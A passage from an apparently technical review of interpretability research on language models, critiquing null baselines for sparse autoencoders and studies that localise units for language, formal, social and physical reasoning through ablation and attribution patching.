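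Some of their other comparisons are less informative. An SAE whose output directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training. That SAE could still learn a great deal, because a direction that began at right angles to a concept could reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the firing pattern depended on fixed random directions, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

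Each null model supports a different conclusion:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a result well above the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | The network and its activations | The unit is associated with the category |
| Each token's vector, every time it appears | The trained layers | The result depends on which words are in the text |
| The layers after the embeddings | The trained embeddings | Training those layers contributed to the result |
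| All the weights | The network's design and the texts | Training contributed to the result |
| The SAE's directions | The trained network | The SAE's training contributed to the result |
| The direction of each neuron's weights | The size of the weights | The alignment is not a matter of luck |

### Is a random network a fair comparison?

A random network may be too weak a baseline. Almost any training on text will produce units that respond to common phrases, so a detector of "let's break this down" might well score higher than anything in a random network. A partly trained network is a stricter comparison because it has learned some of the simpler patterns, though no choice of network can rule out a lexical confound.

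Random networks can also be too unlike trained ones to be a fair baseline. Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than its own starting weights did, possibly because training changes the overall size of the weights. The choice of random weights can therefore affect the result. In the test with place names, random layers lost some of the information in the embeddings, scoring 38% compared with the embeddings' 45%. Trained layers that score above 38% might only have preserved information that was already there. They would have to score above 45% to show that they added information about location.

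A trained network's features may still be meaningful when they get the same score as a random network's. The features of both networks could have accurate descriptions while the trained network's features represent more complex things, as the entropy results suggest. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned information, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

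If a random network has an equally good feature, that is a strong reason not to use the feature as proof that training taught the model a concept. It doesn't affect claims that are only about when the feature fires. For example, a detector of the word "Stark" is selective for that word whether or not the network learned anything.

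## Neurons for language, formal, social and physical reasoning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions with a contrast called a localizer. They scan people reading sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words, and keep the regions that respond more to the sentences. Researchers now use localizers on language models to look for units that serve a whole mental ability. But language and social reasoning are too broad for a single pair of datasets to represent well. The most convincing study so far uses many tasks for each ability.

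### Sentences and non-words

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same stimuli as the brain studies: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their units were the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units. They compared each unit's activations on the two sets with Welch's t-test and defined the model's language network as the 1% of units with the highest t-values. Because the cutoff is a fixed percentage, every model has a language network by definition.

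They then set these units to zero in ten models and tested the models on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. The average score fell by 28.5 points, from 73.3 to 44.8. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by only 2.4 points. Removing even just the top 0.125% of units lowered it by 12.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random ones.

The units also responded more to new sentences than to scrambled sentences, arithmetic equations or computer code, which is good evidence of selectivity. Removing the units has a large effect, but there is little evidence that the effect is specific to language. Without its language units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". A model in that state would fail at arithmetic too, whereas people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still calculate. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge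 that the model couldn't do any task presented in words.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest a less interesting explanation. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and interfering with them ruins the model. The localizer may have picked out these units. Size alone wouldn't get a unit selected, because multiplying all its activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. But some of these units may also respond consistently to sentences, and a random set would include few of them. In Gemma 2B, removing 0.5% of units at random lowered the score by 0.8 points, while removing 1% lowered it by more than 9. That could happen if one of the three random sets included a few indispensable units. A better control would use random units whose activations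 are as large as those of the localized units.

### Ten stories about beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. The localizer compares ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. They looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones.

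Ten stories per group are too few to pick single units out of 100,000, though they are enough to locate a region in a brain scan. If no unit were related to beliefs and activations were normally distributed, the top 1% of units would still have a Cohen's d above about 1.1 by chance. With 240 items per group, that threshold would be about 0.2.

Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered the average score on a test about characters' beliefs by 4.9 points, compared with 4.8 for random units. Removing the arithmetic units lowered the average score on a mathematics test by 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe these results as mixed. However, their summary chart splits the ten models by whether the units seemed to matter, which they did in four models for theory of mind and three for arithmetic, and tests each group for significance. This is double dipping,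 because they used the same test results to form the groups and to test them.

A follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, covered 16 models and six benchmarks. Removing the selected units did no more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more damage. Removing the arithmetic units also affected the three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

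*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) is more positive, reporting that theory-of-mind networks in 20 models generally contributed to pragmatic tasks, which involve working out what a speaker means. But its control was the least active network, which Jamaa and colleagues' results suggest is an unpredictable baseline.

### Forty-six tasks in place of one contrast

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used 46 tasks from four domains, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning and nine test social reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

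Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. "The keys on the table", for example, requires "are", and "The key on the table" requires "is". For each pair, the researchers gave every neuron $i$ a score:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation just before the answer, and $L$ measures how much more likely the model is to give the original prompt's answer than the alternative. This method, attribution patching, estimates how much $L$ would change if the neuron had its activation from the other prompt. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two prompts and influences the answer.

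For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over the task's pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. For every two tasks, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

To test causal role, they took the neurons selected for one task and changed their activations while the model did another task. Each neuron received the value it would have had on the other task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't:

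| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1.

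This design has two advantages over a localizer. First, it uses several tasks per category as replicates. With only one task, researchers can't tell whether a neuron serves the category or just that task. With several, a neuron that responds only to the wording of one buoyancy problem won't add to the overlap between physical tasks. Second, the ablation measures damage on tasks that weren't used to select the neurons, which avoids double dipping. The ablation also uses neurons from other domains as the comparison, which is a stricter control than random units because those neurons are important for other tasks.

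### Shuffling the domain labels

The 46 tasks form 1,035 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each task belongs to 45 of them. Han and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, shuffling the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap each time. Shuffling whole tasks preserves the dependence between pairs, just as shuffling the labels of whole texts preserves the dependence between tokens.

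The real difference was significant at p < 0.0001 in every model. When the four domains were tested separately, the overlap result was significant in all of them. The ablation result was significant in every domain except social reasoning, where p was 0.074 for the effect of ablating social neurons on other tasks and 0.146 for the effect of ablating other neurons on social tasks. The social effect is in the same direction as the others, but the evidence that social neurons have a specific causal role is weaker.

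### Selective but not exclusive

Two random lists that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%. If two lists of equal length have a share $s$ of their neurons in common, the overlap is $s/(2-s)$, so we can convert the averages into numbers of neurons:

| Source of the two lists | Jaccard overlap | Share of each list in common | Neurons in common, for lists of 2,000 |
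|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 12.9% | 23% | about 460 |
| Different domains | 3.0% | 6% | about 120 |
| Chosen at random | 0.05% | 0.1% | 2 |

The overlap between domains is therefore about 60 times what chance would produce, partly because the important neurons of all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. But even if every list came from the same fifth of the model's neurons, the chance overlap would be only 0.25%. Many neurons must therefore help with tasks in more than one domain.

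The same table also limits what "physical-reasoning neurons" can mean, because two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their neurons. Han and colleagues show that the lists cluster by domain, but don't test whether individual neurons are specific to one. An easy way to test this would be to count the neurons that appear on three or more of the nine physical lists, then check how many of them also appear on the other 37 lists. In a model with 1.8 million neurons, we would expect fewer than one neuron to appear on three or more physical lists if the lists were unrelated.

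The separation between domains also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis at four cut-offs, using all six models for overlap and Qwen2.5-32B for ablation:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance overlap | Accuracy lost within domains (points) | Accuracy lost across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
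| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Same-domain and cross-domain results differ significantly in every row, but the size of the difference varies greatly. At 0.05%, the overlap within domains is more than five times the overlap across them, but at 5% it is only 1.4 times. Some of that decline is inevitable because larger lists overlap more by chance. But the larger lists also do much more damage to other domains, so the neurons further down the rankings are less specialised.

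### Misleading a neuron and removing it

The main ablation gives neurons values that point towards the wrong answer. This keeps their activations realistic, but it reduces accuracy more than removing the neurons' information would. Han and colleagues also replaced each activation with its average over a body of text. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy in the neurons' own domain by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, 1.9 for social reasoning and 1.8 for physical reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell by about 0.6 points in each case. The effects remain specific, but the model mostly works without these neurons, perhaps because others compensate.

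Minimal pairs also miss some of what tasks have in common. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, even if it is essential to the task. The lists therefore include neurons that help distinguish one answer from the other, but leave out any general-purpose neurons that every task needs. The true overlap between domains could be considerably higher than 3%.

This may explain why the two sets of "language" units behave so differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues' units distinguish meaningful text from nonsense, and a model without them can't do any task in words. Han and colleagues' neurons distinguish, for example, singular from plural, and changing them lowers accuracy in other domains by less than half a point. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test grammatical agreement, and Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Different types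 of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that different kinds of agreement depend on the same units, so "grammar neurons" might be a more accurate name for the neurons Han and colleagues found.

### Are 46 tasks 46 replicates?

The permutation test treats every task as a separate observation, but some are near copies of one another. Three of the language tasks test agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and a noun. The nine arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of sum in digits and in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which asks for the physical outcome, gives two solved examples and presents a new case. Those seven make up 21 of the 36 pairs of physical tasks. If they share neurons because of the template, the overlap will still count in the test as evidence for a physical-reasoning domain.

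A stricter test would group similar tasks into families and shuffle the domain labels among families. It would also exclude pairs of tasks from the same family when calculating the overlap within a domain. One reasonable grouping gives 14 families, which can be divided among the domains in about a million ways, so a strong effect could still be highly significant.

The existing tasks also allow a direct test of the template's effect. Like the seven physical tasks, three of the social tasks (two about norms and one about emotions) give two solved examples before the new case. If format matters more than domain, the lists for these three should resemble those of the physical tasks more than those of the other six social tasks.

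Templates probably can't explain all of the overlap. Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do, even though arithmetic problems look very different from Python functions.

The researchers also checked whether tasks in the same domain overlap merely because their prompts have similar words or meanings. They grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping by neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.12 for vocabulary and 0.39 for the best measure of sentence meaning.

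A second check used regression to estimate how much more two tasks overlap if they belong to the same domain, controlling for prompt similarity. The effect was significant with all four measures of similarity, but it was only 0.14 standard deviations with the best measure of sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Much of the overlap is therefore associated with similarity in meaning. This isn't necessarily a confound, since problems about floating and sinking have to mention objects and liquids. A better way to separate domain from meaning would be to write prompts about people that require physical reasoning, and prompts about objects that require arithmetic.

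### GPT-2 as a control

Han and colleagues argue against a confound in the prompts mainly by comparing with GPT-2 small, which should show the same clusters if the datasets alone produced them. GPT-2 small got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains, where it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts.

In GPT-2, overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them (p = 0.0003), compared with at least 3.5 times in the larger models. Most of the effect came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05). This supports the claim that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on something GPT-2 lacks.

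However, that something may not be reasoning. GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and has no training in following instructions. It has only 36,864 neurons of the kind studied, so a 0.1% quota would leave 37 per task. One shared neuron would change the Jaccard overlap by more than a percentage point, and this noise makes any clustering harder to detect. GPT-2 was also largely insensitive to the difference between the two prompts, so its results can't show what happens in a model that understands the prompts but solves them by a shortcut.

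One weak model is therefore a useful check but not a sufficient control. Partly trained versions of a large model would be much better controls. OLMo-2-32B, one of the six models, has public checkpoints from different stages of training, so researchers could test whether each domain's clusters appear when the model learns to solve that domain's tasks or earlier.

The six large models are good replicates for a claim about language models in general, and their patterns of overlap are similar. But they all did the same tasks, so their agreement can't rule out a confound in the templates.

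### Results that seem to conflict

Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and word categories, with five that require reasoning or knowledge. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between a model's components that reproduces at least 85% of its performance. The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two language tasks and 0.11 for a language task and a reasoning or knowledge task, so they found no distinct language network by this measure.

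The ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 is about 1.4, the same as Han and colleagues found when they kept 5% of neurons. The studies differ in other ways, including model size and task variety, but their results may be compatible. The few most important neurons could be fairly specialised even if the whole mechanism behind a task isn't.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task with another task's circuit, which gave clearer evidence of separation. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median score was 0.11 when both tasks were language tasks, 0.14 when neither was, and only 0.01 to 0.05 when one was. Circuits for tasks of the same kind were somewhat more interchangeable, but a typical circuit still recovered little of the model's performance on another task.

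*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* concludes that language models lack the highly localised specialisation seen in some brains and instead spread skills across groups of modules. The modest overlap within Han and colleagues' domains fits this conclusion better than their comparison with the human brain suggests.

The measure of importance can also change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons for Chinese and English in 17 models by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient. Removing the Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English in every model, but the English neurons were not clearly specific to English in 12 of them. With a different measure of importance, the asymmetry between the languages reversed. Han and colleagues varied the cut-off and the type of ablation, but they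 selected all their neurons by attribution patching, so another measure could produce different lists and a different amount of overlap.
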